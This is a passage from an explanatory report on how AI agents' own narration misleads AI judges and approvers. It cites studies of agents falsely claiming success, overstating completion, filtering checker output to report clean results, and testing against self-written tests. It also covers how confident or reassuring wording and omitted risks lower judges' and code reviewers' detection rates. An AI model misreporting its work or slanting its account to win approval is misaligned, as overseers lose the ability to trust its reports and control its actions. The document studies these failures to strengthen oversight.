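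The judges might also be swayed because they read screenshots poorly and rely on the text instead. The researchers tested this with GPT-4o by replacing every screenshot with a written caption from GPT-5-mini. Invented progress then raised false approvals by 17.5 percentage points, from about 23% to about 41%, and the flip rate was 32.7%. Poor vision may explain some of the effect, but much of it remained when the evidence was in words. The test covered only one judge, and a caption can leave out the detail that reveals the error.

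### How the judges went wrong

Four errors recurred in the examined cases where a correct refusal turned into an approval. In the booking example, the judge gave more weight to the agent's explanation than to the evidence.

Judges also changed their interpretation of what the task required. In one run, the agent had to find cruises through the Suez Canal in April and May 2025 and list their durations. It clicked through several irrelevant pages of a travel website and reported that it had found nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash at first failed the run, noting that the agent should have tried other pages. After a rewrite presented the same clicks as a systematic search, Gemini accepted showing that no such cruises existed as a valid outcome. In another run, the agent had to find the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in a district of San Francisco in 2021. It found only the sale of an office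 complex, recognised that this was the wrong kind of building and asked whether it should continue. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the run after a rewrite that changed only the style.

Some judges mistook effort for completion, for instance when an agent described its search as systematic but had looked at only some of the relevant results. Others accepted excuses. One agent failed to identify a hotel and sent a message through a contact form instead, and the judge accepted this as a satisfactory workaround for the website's supposed problems.

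These are selected cases, and judges make similar mistakes without any rewriting. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies persistent errors by judges of phone agents, including missing a constraint, such as a specific date, and overlooking that the agent did only part of the task. The rewritten text seems to have made an existing weakness worse.

Telling a judge to check every step does not necessarily make it check what the agent writes. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk where a script handles each request correctly, then introduced one fault at a time, so each faulty run has a correct twin. For four types of fault that did not change the final reply, a judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the correct twins just as often, so it had not detected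 the faults.

The same model, Qwen 2.5 14B, did much better when it was given all the steps and told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults of those four types, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, and none of 100 correct runs. In another 50 runs, the actions were correct but the reply included one of four invented sentences, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge flagged one of these sentences all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. This is a small, older model working on one artificial task, but its mistake resembles Gemini's in the booking example, in that it read the claim without looking for an action to support it.

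### Two agents that wrote differently while working

The simpler experiment in *Gaming the Judge* compared a plain-spoken agent with a confident one on 50 web tasks. Both were based on GPT-5-mini, and the confident agent was also told to present problems as minor. Their true success rates were nearly identical. As judges, GLM-4.1V overstated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points and GPT-4o overstated it by 22.9 points, or roughly ten or eleven runs out of 50.

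Narration probably doesn't account for all of the 19.6 and 22.9 points. Each figure is the gap between the confident agent's judged and true success rates, and a lenient judge overstates any agent's success. If 30% of the runs really succeeded, then at its error rates on the original text in the main experiment, GPT-4o would wrongly pass about 20 runs in every 100 and wrongly fail two or three. That already overstates success by about 18 points. The effect of narration is instead the difference between the two agents' judged success rates, and the confident agent's rate was substantially higher.

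The two agents may have failed in different ways, and some failures look more like success than others. Their instructions also differed in more than tone, because an agent that presents problems as minor discloses less about them.

### Evidence from newer judges

All nine judges date from 2024 or 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with judges from 2026. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, as judges with tools. They could query the database or run the code an agent had left behind, so they did not have to rely on anyone's account of it.

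Brown and colleagues recorded each judge's verdict, then added a note claiming that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. The note was false whenever the original verdict was correct. It overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset, and 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts across all five datasets. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, as the task required, but still followed the note and failed the run.

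A panel of models classified these reversals by comparing each one with the judge's original run. For the two Claude judges, it attributed 67% and 75% of the reversals to deference, meaning that the judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, then overrode it. In the booking example, by contrast, Gemini apparently never compared the claim with the click. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often in runs where they investigated for longer. The two open models in the study showed the reverse pattern.

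The 40% figure probably overstates how much an agent's own text would sway these judges. When Brown and colleagues placed the note inside the trajectory, as if the agent had written it, the effect was roughly half as large. An agent seeking approval would also claim success, but on four of the five datasets, false claims of success overturned fewer correct verdicts than false claims of failure. Claims of success had more effect only on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs.

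Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the note for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Telling the judge that the run contained a certain kind of error swayed it far more than asking it to check for that error. More decisive wording increased the effect. This fits *Gaming the Judge*, where false claims had the most effect, more than a confident tone.

Newer judges may flag more claims as unsupported. In *EJAI* (2026), a study of AI tools for public debate about data centres, GPT-4o flagged 3.8% of 185 claims as unsupported, GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5%, and human raters flagged 9.5%. Astra agreed with the raters slightly less often than GPT-4o did, but agreement is a poor measure here of how well a judge separates supported from unsupported claims, because a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the raters about 90% of the time. The task was also quite different from judging an agent's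 run.

Recent judges also make many mistakes when there is no narration to mislead them. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves carrying out pairs of slightly different computer tasks, then created failures by matching each recording with the other task's instruction. On the harder part of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 25% of the mismatched recordings and rejected 23% of the correct ones, while GPT-5.5 passed 10% and rejected 28%. Opus 4.7 passed one mismatched recording in which a message went to the wrong Slack channel. The judges were least reliable at identifying this kind of failure, in which the intended work gets done but with a harmful side effect, even though preventing such side effects is an approver's main job.

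*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports a similar effect when agents wrongly signal that they have finished. Judges often took a confident closing message as evidence of success. But on AppWorld, a set of simulated app tasks where the agents wrote no closing message, the best judge still scored only 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Judges there seem to have taken long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success. So judges can still be misled without narration, and *Gaming the Judge* found that removing the agent's reasoning also made them miss more real successes.

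### From finished runs to pending actions

Some labels in *Gaming the Judge* may be wrong, because GPT-5 decided which of the 500 new runs had succeeded. One person checked 50 of them and agreed with GPT-5 every time, but the reported scores imply that only two or four of those runs were successes. The check is therefore better evidence that GPT-5 labeled failures correctly, which is what matters for measuring false approvals. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini may still look better than they are, because models from the same developer could share GPT-5's mistakes.

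The model that rewrote the narration had information that the run had failed and instructions to make it look successful. An agent often lacks that information, so its own narration would usually be less slanted. But an agent that had learned from many verdicts might be more persuasive than the rewriting model, which had only one attempt at each run.

Agents sometimes write unfaithful narration without being told to. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page without having taken the snapshot that would show it. The agent then created two calendar events from the supposed booking and told the user that the booking was complete. The judge in that study could generally identify false claims of success by comparing them with the tool calls.

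An approver also decides at a different moment. If the agent in the Beppu example had gone on to pay for the room, the payment would have been the step that needed approval. By then the wrong click would have been several steps back, and the agent would have just written that the dates were correct. An approver could still find the click in the full record, but not from the payment and the explanation alone. The payment page might show the dates in either case.

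The failed runs in the web study mostly involved incomplete or incorrect work, whereas an approver has to decide whether an action is permissible. Invented progress is often irrelevant to that decision, but it matters when the invented step is a precaution, such as checking the remote branches for unfinished work before deleting them. Reinterpreting the task affects approval more directly, because the user's request authorises the action. In the branch example, the verdict depends on whether "clean up old branches" covers the remote ones, and a judge that accepts a convenient reading of the task is likely to get this wrong.

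The researchers chose web agents because these agents could not manipulate the pages they visited, so the screenshots were independent evidence. A coding agent can create files and write its own tests, so its approver may have to judge evidence that the agent produced.

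## How much is an agent's claim that it did the work and ran the tests worth?

Coding agents usually finish a task with a short report that the work is done and the tests pass. An approver may read it just before a step that is hard to undo, such as merging code into a shared project or deploying it to users. The approver should give the report less weight the more often the agent would have written the same words about bad work.

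### What a claim adds to the odds

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence E:

LR = P(E | the work is sound) / P(E | the work is unsound)

Here P(E | …) is the probability of seeing E in that case. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after seeing E = odds before × LR

Suppose that 80% of an agent's submissions are sound, so the odds that a given one is sound are 4 to 1. The agent writes "done and tested" on 98% of its sound submissions and 70% of its unsound ones. The claim is therefore 1.4 times as likely to appear on sound work (0.98/0.70), so seeing it raises the odds to 5.6 to 1, or a probability of about 85%. Suppose also that a genuine test log accompanies 95% of sound submissions and 5% of unsound ones. The log is 19 times as likely to accompany sound work, so it raises the odds from the original 4 to 1 to 76 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. The table applies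 these invented rates to 1,000 submissions.

| What the approver sees | Sound | Unsound | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any submission | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| "Done and tested" | 784 | 140 | 85% |
| No such claim | 16 | 60 | 21% |
| Genuine test log | 760 | 10 | 99% |

The agent's claim raises the probability that its work is sound only from 80% to 85%. A missing claim is much stronger evidence, because the agent omits the claim for 2% of sound work and 30% of unsound work, a ratio of 1 to 15 against the work. If the agent made the claim on every submission, the ratio for the claim would be exactly 1 and the approver would learn nothing from it.

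A test log is strong evidence that an agent's work is sound only if it would be hard to get for unsound work. A log that the test program writes and the agent cannot edit is therefore stronger evidence than one the agent types into its report.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the sender can make it without effort or penalty and the receiver cannot verify it. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The message can carry information if the two want similar outcomes, but it can carry less as their interests diverge, and past a certain point the receiver does best to ignore it. An agent that needs approval to finish its task has a reason to claim success whether or not it succeeded.

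The cheap-talk model assumes that the sender knows the truth and chooses its words to get what it wants. A language model may instead write "all tests pass" because reports usually end that way. The likelihood ratio applies in both cases, since it depends only on how often the words appear with good work and how often they appear with bad work. Running the tests would check the claim, so it is cheap talk only to an approver that cannot or does not run them.

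### How often agents claim success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measures the rate of success claims among failures, which is the denominator of the ratio. One of its two sources is tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks whether the agent left the database in the required state. Eight recent models failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of the failures, or 36%, the agent's last message clearly claimed success. A text-matching rule sorted the messages and agreed with a human reader on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

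The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. An agent can claim success in at most 100% of the cases where it succeeds, so the claim's likelihood ratio (how many times more common it is after success than after failure) cannot exceed 1 divided by this share. On these tasks, the ratio was therefore at most 7.7 for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 for the Qwen model. An approver needs to know how the particular agent behaves before it can tell how much the claim is worth. Extra reasoning did not help the Qwen model, because it used that reasoning to explain why the request should have gone through instead of checking whether it had.

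The rate of false claims also varied by setting. Agents claimed success in a little under half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, but telecom was the only setting with such a check, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

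In AppWorld, the paper's other source, an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs in which they reported anything, so their reports had a ratio of exactly 1.

The published counts also allow an estimate for the two designs that sometimes admitted failure. These agents wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, of which 1,425 had failed, and "fail" in 454 runs, all of which had failed. They therefore claimed success in all 589 successful runs and in 76% of the failed ones, so a claim of success was 1.3 times as likely after a successful run as after a failed one. Reading "success" should have raised an approver's estimate of the chance of success only from 24% to 29%. The agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, so the ratio may not hold for current models.

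### Unfaithful reports in real projects

Benchmark tasks have a definite right answer, which everyday software work often lacks. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on real projects. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes where a developer objected to the agent's actions, and a second pass removed episodes that the conversation did not support. In 22.58% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent reported its own work inaccurately. In one, the agent said that all ten parts of a task were complete, and the developer immediately hit an error because the database lacked a column.

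That percentage is a share of complaints rather than of reports, and it leaves out false claims that nobody noticed. Tang and colleagues also found that the share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of complaints fell. The rise was not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions alone. Inaccurate self-reports were more frequent in command-line sessions, which became more common over the period, so that shift may explain part of the rise.

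In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined one of the two collections behind that study more closely. The collection, SWE-chat, holds sessions from public projects whose developers agreed to have them logged. The researchers selected cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the session's records and could classify 339 of 395. Two researchers coded the claims independently, with an average agreement of 0.757, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

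| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent updated one form and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that the check had run, then reported a clean result |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named the cause of a silent audio player as a fact, although no test had isolated it |
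| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged before the fix existed |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.)

Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. In nearly a third of the 339 claims, the agent exaggerated how complete the work was. In others, it said the code would handle a condition that it did not handle, or treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. In one case the agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong branch, so the developer still did not have the work. An approver looking for signs of real work in this session would have found many, even though the request had not been met.

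Because cases that someone noticed cannot show how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues sampled 500 other sessions and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims with the full record up to that point, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it made a specific assertion that went beyond the record. A missing test alone was not enough.

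By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left some claims unresolved for lack of evidence but still counted those reports in the total.

Most individual claims were nevertheless accurate. The accuracy figures for an automatic detector in the same paper imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. An approver also can't turn the 37.24% figure into a likelihood ratio without knowing how often the same claims accompany sound and unsound work. An agent can exaggerate when reporting on acceptable work.

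After a developer challenged a false claim, correcting it took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). In a tenth of cases, the agent time exceeded 32 minutes. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in about 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. Some of this effort and dissatisfaction came from the faulty work itself, since the exchanges include finishing and repairing it. Yang and colleagues also did not match the comparison sessions for difficulty.

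### Fabrication, honest error and true results about something else

An agent's report can be unfaithful because the agent invented something, made a mistake, or cited a real result that does not support the claim. An approver needs a different check for each.

Fabrication means reporting a step that never took place. Only 13 of the 339 disputed claims (3.8%) misreported the agent's own actions, and some of these may have been slips. One agent listed seven places where it had added a pop-up hint, but in one of them it had only loaded the component without displaying it. Session logs seldom show whether such an error was deliberate. When Tang and colleagues assigned causes to inaccurate self-reports, 48% of the labels were "cannot determine". The approver does not need to know the cause, because an agent's claim to have run the tests is unsupported if the record contains no command that ran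 them.

An agent makes an honest error when it misreads something that did happen. After creating four new task files, one agent reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The files existed, and anyone could find the mistake by recounting.

A wrong claim is harder to catch when the agent supports it with a true result about something else, because the approver will find a real success in the record. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed on the previous version, but the new one had not started. Another agent tested a plugin only with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

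An agent can also write tests that reflect its own misunderstanding of the task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming projects, with and without a page of general rules, and graded the results with tests hidden from the agents. With the rules, OpenAI's Codex reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests did. The tests Codex had written itself had passed. One rule called for idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and Codex made them a requirement even though the tasks had not asked for them.

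The hidden tests follow Dhuri's reading of the tasks, in which the task overrides the rule. Another reader might have agreed with Codex. The 11 steps come from only four projects, and later steps build on earlier ones, so they do not show how often this happens. The other three agents worked with the same rules and lost almost nothing on the hidden tests.

In these cases, a passing test log is weaker evidence than in the worked example, where a genuine log accompanied only 5% of unsound submissions. If an agent writes its own tests, more of its unsound work will pass them. If 40% of unsound submissions came with a genuine log, the ratio would fall from 19 to about 2.4, and the log would raise confidence from 80% to only about 90%. So an approver that sees a passing log still has to find out who wrote the tests, which version of the code they ran on and what they covered.

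### Why admissions deserve more weight

Agents sometimes report that they did not finish, or that something does not work. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked such reports using a benchmark that asks coding agents to build or improve other AI agents to a customer's specification. For two of the benchmark's three types of task, they compared each final report with the commands the agent had run, the files it had delivered and the feedback it had received. AI tools proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

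In 40 of the 61 final reports, the agent claimed to have completed the work, and in the other 21 it admitted partial completion or failure. The records contradicted nine of the completion claims and none of the admissions.

In four of the nine, the agent said its code worked or had passed a check, although it had never run the code in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another, Qwen3.6 received feedback that scored both practice cases at 5 out of 100, and one round later it described its work as complete and validated.

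Even if the records would contradict 13% of admissions in the long run, a sample of only 21 would contain no contradictions about one time in twenty. If the nine contradictions had been scattered at random over the 61 reports, they would all have landed among the 40 assertions less than 2% of the time. That calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the same five models wrote all the reports. A report that claims less also contains fewer statements that the record could contradict.

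Another reason for caution is that most of the delivered work was poor, so an admission of failure was likely to be true no matter what prompted it. The AppWorld counts weaken this objection. About 24% of those runs succeeded, so if the agents had written "fail" at random, roughly 108 of their 454 admissions would have been wrong, but none were. Although those agents ran on older models, the sample is much larger and shows the same pattern.

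The asymmetry also fits the agent's incentives. An agent that needs approval benefits if the approver believes all is well, whether or not it is, while a false admission would only bring it a refusal or more work. It therefore has little reason to admit a problem unless there is one, which is why the missing claim in the worked example counted so heavily against the submission.

This argument applies only to the fault the agent admits and does not make the rest of the report more credible. An agent could learn to admit minor faults to make its larger claims seem more believable. If it attached the same caveat to every submission, the ratio would return to 1.

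An approver can give an admission more weight without automatically refusing the action. If the agent writes that it has not run the tests on the final version, the approver can ask for that run and then decide. Automatic refusal gives the agent a reason to leave out the admission next time. Judges may already lean toward refusal, since the code judges that Moon and colleagues tested became harsher when a comment admitted inexperience.

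### Whether judges check before they believe

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also tested whether judges could tell false successes from real ones. It scored each judge by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the tau2-bench runs under several sets of instructions, some telling them to check the tool results or go through the run turn by turn. No combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65.

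A lack of information does not explain this result. Even when the judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent was supposed to take, the best of them reached only 0.63. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 when it read the whole run and 0.64, the highest score of all, when it read the run without the agent's closing message. Removing that message also raised the scores of three of the other four judges. With only about 200 runs, differences of this size could be due to chance, but they suggest that the closing message made the judges worse overall.

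A more direct experiment applied the fixed-action test to runs in which the agent had failed and admitted it. GPT-4o rewrote only the closing message so that it claimed success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 runs (24%). Noise probably explains few of these changes, because both judges ran at the setting that minimises random variation.

The judges also rated runs as far more likely to have failed when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. Some difference is reasonable, since an admission is good evidence of failure, but a judge that had compared the tool calls with the request should have failed both kinds of run.

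All five judges are older models. In Yang and colleagues' study, the much newer GPT-6 Astra still missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports, even though it was given the underlying records and asked to look for such claims. An approver would probably miss more, because it is instructed to decide whether an action may go ahead, and checking the agent's report is at most part of that task.

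In the branch-deletion example, the approver should give very little weight to the agent's bare claim that every remote branch is already merged and can be deleted without losing work. It should give a great deal of weight to the output of a command that compared the branches, provided the command covered every branch on the deletion list and nobody has added work to them since.

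## What happens when a risky action is described as safe, or its risk is left out?

An agent can mislead an approver by describing a risky action as safe or by leaving out the risk, even if it doesn't misreport any of its work. Most evidence on safe-sounding descriptions comes from code review, where models look for security vulnerabilities. There is less evidence on omission, and the best of it comes from medical notes.

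### Telling a reviewer that the code has no bugs

Before testing deployed review tools, Alexopoulos and colleagues ran a larger experiment on how the wording of a security check affects its result. They drew 250 pairs of files from CrossVul, a collection of security fixes in real projects. Each pair is a file with a known vulnerability and the same file after the fix. Removing three vulnerable files that contained only an error message left 497 files. Half the fixes changed five lines or fewer, while the median file had 707 lines, so the two versions in a pair are hard to tell apart.

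Six models checked every file under five sets of instructions, 14,910 queries in total. The neutral set did not comment on the code's security. Two sets suggested or asserted that the code was vulnerable, and two suggested or asserted that it was not. The task and the answer format stayed the same.

The table compares the neutral instructions with the strong assertion that the code was free of bugs. Flagging a vulnerable file counts as a correct refusal, and flagging a patched file counts as a false refusal. The gap in the last column is the first rate minus the second, which Alexopoulos and colleagues do not report.

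| Model | Vulnerable files flagged | Patched files flagged | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.4 → 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 2.7 → 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 1.6 → 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 0.0 → 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 1.7 → 20.6 |
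| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 7.7 → 17.6 |

GPT-4o-mini flagged 240 of the 247 vulnerable files under neutral instructions, but only 9 when the instructions described the code as safe. Claude Opus 4.5 was by far the least affected, and its detection rate fell by about 7 percentage points.

Merely suggesting that the code was safe had much less effect on most models. Detection fell to 74.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 14.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but by less than two percentage points for the other four. Instructions that suggested or asserted a vulnerability made little difference to five of the six models because they already flagged nearly everything. Claude 3.5 Haiku had room to flag more, but a hint that the code might contain bugs instead lowered its detection rate from 68.4% to 43.7%.

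### A change in strictness

GPT-4o-mini's fall from 97.2% to 3.6% reflects a change in strictness rather than a loss of ability. The model flagged nearly every file under neutral instructions and passed nearly every file when told that the code was safe. In both cases, it could barely tell vulnerable files from patched ones.

The two newest models became less strict too, but the gap between vulnerable and patched files grew. For Opus 4.5 it went from about 8 points to about 18, and for Sonnet 4.5 from about 2 to about 21. Part of the rise comes simply from these models no longer flagging almost everything, an extreme at which the gap is always small. (With this many files, chance alone would produce a rise as large as Opus 4.5's about one time in fifty.)

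Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked whether each flag on a vulnerable file named the actual vulnerability. Under neutral instructions, Opus 4.5 named it in 54.0% of its correct detections and Sonnet 4.5 in 42.4%. When the models were told the code was bug-free, the shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that the number of files in which the model found the real flaw rose from about 128 to 135 for Opus and from about 102 to 109 for Sonnet. The net loss of detections therefore came entirely from flags with a wrong or vague reason. An approver that refuses a bad action for the wrong reason still prevents the damage, but it will often refuse a harmless action for the same reason.

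Some of the patched files contained other bugs, so not every flag on them was wrong. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 flags raised on patched files under neutral instructions and found that 25% pointed to real defects. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. If that share holds for all its flags in this condition, Opus 4.5 wrongly flagged about 37% of the patched files, rather than 88%. It is therefore better at telling sound code from defective code than the 8-point gap suggests. But nobody checked the flags that remained under the bug-free assertion. If many of the flags that disappeared were correct, the wider gap overstates the improvement.

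As with Moon and colleagues' code comments, the gaps between the flag rates for vulnerable and patched files would shrink if only the vulnerable files included the reassurance. Opus 4.5 would then flag 88.8% of vulnerable files and 88.0% of patched ones. Sonnet 4.5 would flag 75.5% of vulnerable files and 95.7% of patched ones, so it would approve vulnerable files more often than patched ones.

### The wording of the task

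In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) also kept the code fixed, but varied the description of its author, the wording of the task and the reported result of an earlier automated check. They tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main test set contained 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 benign counterparts.

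The models reviewed code under two pairs of instructions, each with a reassuring and an alarming version. In the first pair, the reassuring version mentioned the benefit of clearing safe code, and the alarming one mentioned the consequences of missing a vulnerability. In the second, the reassuring version told the model to verify that the code followed security guidelines, and the alarming one told it to look for violations. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more of the code each model flagged under the alarming wording.

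| Model | Benefit or cost: vulnerable code | Benefit or cost: benign code | Verify or look for violations: vulnerable code | Verify or look for violations: benign code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9 | 20.6 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.3 | 30.6 | 15.0 | 10.6 |

The wording of the task had the largest average effect of the three and was the only one to move all eight models in the expected direction. It also moved verdicts on vulnerable and benign code by similar amounts. Across all models and types of context, each extra point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms (regression slope 0.994, 95% interval 0.916 to 1.073). Shahriar and colleagues compare context to a volume knob because it made a model more or less willing to call code vulnerable, but no better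 at telling vulnerable code from benign code.

For the three commercial models, the wording changed false alarms slightly more than detections, so discrimination was 0.2 to 6.5 points higher with reassuring wording than with alarming wording. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as the results for the two Claude 4.5 models.

In one pair of instructions, mentioning the benefit of clearing safe code lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while warning about missed vulnerabilities hardly changed it. In the other pair, telling the model to look for violations raised detection by 16 points, while asking it to verify compliance lowered it by only 3.5. Developers therefore set an approver's strictness through wording that may seem neutral, and they can choose it deliberately by measuring both missed problems and false alarms.

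A claim about the result of an earlier check is closer to what an agent might write. When the prompt stated that an automated analysis had found the code safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6's vulnerability detection rate was about 12 percentage points lower than under the neutral prompt. The vaguer statement that the code had passed its checks before merging lowered the rate by only about 2 points. GPT 5.2's detection rate hardly changed with reassurance, but it fell by 9 points when the prompt stated that an analysis had found the code vulnerable.

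A genuine earlier check is evidence, so it is reasonable for a model to give its result some weight, but Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models did not do so sensibly. After an alarming result, false alarms on benign code rose about as much as detections, which should not have happened if the result had only made the models look harder. Models also changed verdicts without finding the flaw. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 began to flag vulnerable code after the prompt attributed it to a security expert. It identified the real vulnerability in two cases, part of it in two more, and the wrong problem in the other five. The prompt limited explanations to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning.

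Descriptions of the author and earlier results swayed models more about vulnerabilities they could find only by following values or program states through the code than about those with a recognisable surface pattern. An approver may likewise be harder to sway about an obviously destructive command than about one whose danger depends on what is stored where.

Both experiments put the wording in the reviewer's own instructions. The operator normally writes these, so there is good reason to trust them, whereas an agent's text is part of the material under review. The same words should therefore have less effect when they come from an agent. But deployed reviewers, which mostly dismissed fixed claims of authority, accepted most of the known-vulnerable changes when the descriptions were tailored to them. The figures for framing are therefore a poor estimate of what an agent could achieve.

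### What silence should tell the approver

In the branch-deletion example, the slanted account left out that the branches were on a shared server and that nobody had checked them for unfinished work, but it did not call the deletion safe. Economists have studied such omissions since the early 1980s in models of verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold evidence but, unlike in cheap talk, cannot fake it.

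Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the central result in separate papers in 1981. If the sender can prove any true claim and the reader is suitably sceptical, the sender reveals everything in equilibrium. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives this result as the starting point for the later literature.

Suppose the agent has run a command that counts how many of ten branches contain unmerged work. Every count from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and the agent can attach the command's genuine output or leave it out. If the approver infers nothing from a missing output, it will expect a count of 5, so an agent with a lower count does better by attaching the output. Once the approver takes this into account, a missing output implies a count from 5 to 10, which averages 7.5, so agents with counts of 5, 6 or 7 attach it too. The remaining counts average 9, so an agent with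 8 attaches the output, and then so does an agent with 9. Only an agent with a count of 10 has no reason to disclose it, so the approver can infer from a missing output that all ten branches contain unmerged work. Economists call this process unravelling.

Many people do not treat missing information as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game between senders with private information and receivers who had to act on what they were told. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions. A model that approves actions may be like a receiver without feedback, because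 it usually starts each review afresh and is not told what happened after it allowed an action.

Unravelling also fails if the reader does not know what the sender could have reported. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which the sender may have no evidence, so a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about a buyer who does not know whether the seller has learned the quality of the product. In the branch example, an approver that sees no count cannot tell whether the agent never ran it or withheld a bad result, unless the approver has the record of the agent's commands. The agent can also avoid unwelcome evidence by not looking for it, and then even a complete record will not contain that evidence.

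*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) mentions two further obstacles, the cost of disclosing and evidence that the reader can only partly verify. Both affect honest agents. A submission that listed every conceivable risk of every command would be too long to be useful, so even an honest agent leaves some risks out for brevity.

Another problem is that an approver can only allow or refuse. According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), full unravelling can fail when the receiver has too few possible actions to adjust its response to small changes in belief. Suppose the approver allows the deletion if it expects at most five unmerged branches. If no agent ever attaches the count, the approver expects five and allows every deletion, even one of ten unmerged branches, so no agent has a reason to start attaching it. If the approver instead refuses whenever the count is missing, agents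 with a count of five or less will attach it, and the approver will refuse the others. Both patterns are stable, so the result depends on how the approver treats a missing count by default.

### Reporting three passes out of ten checks

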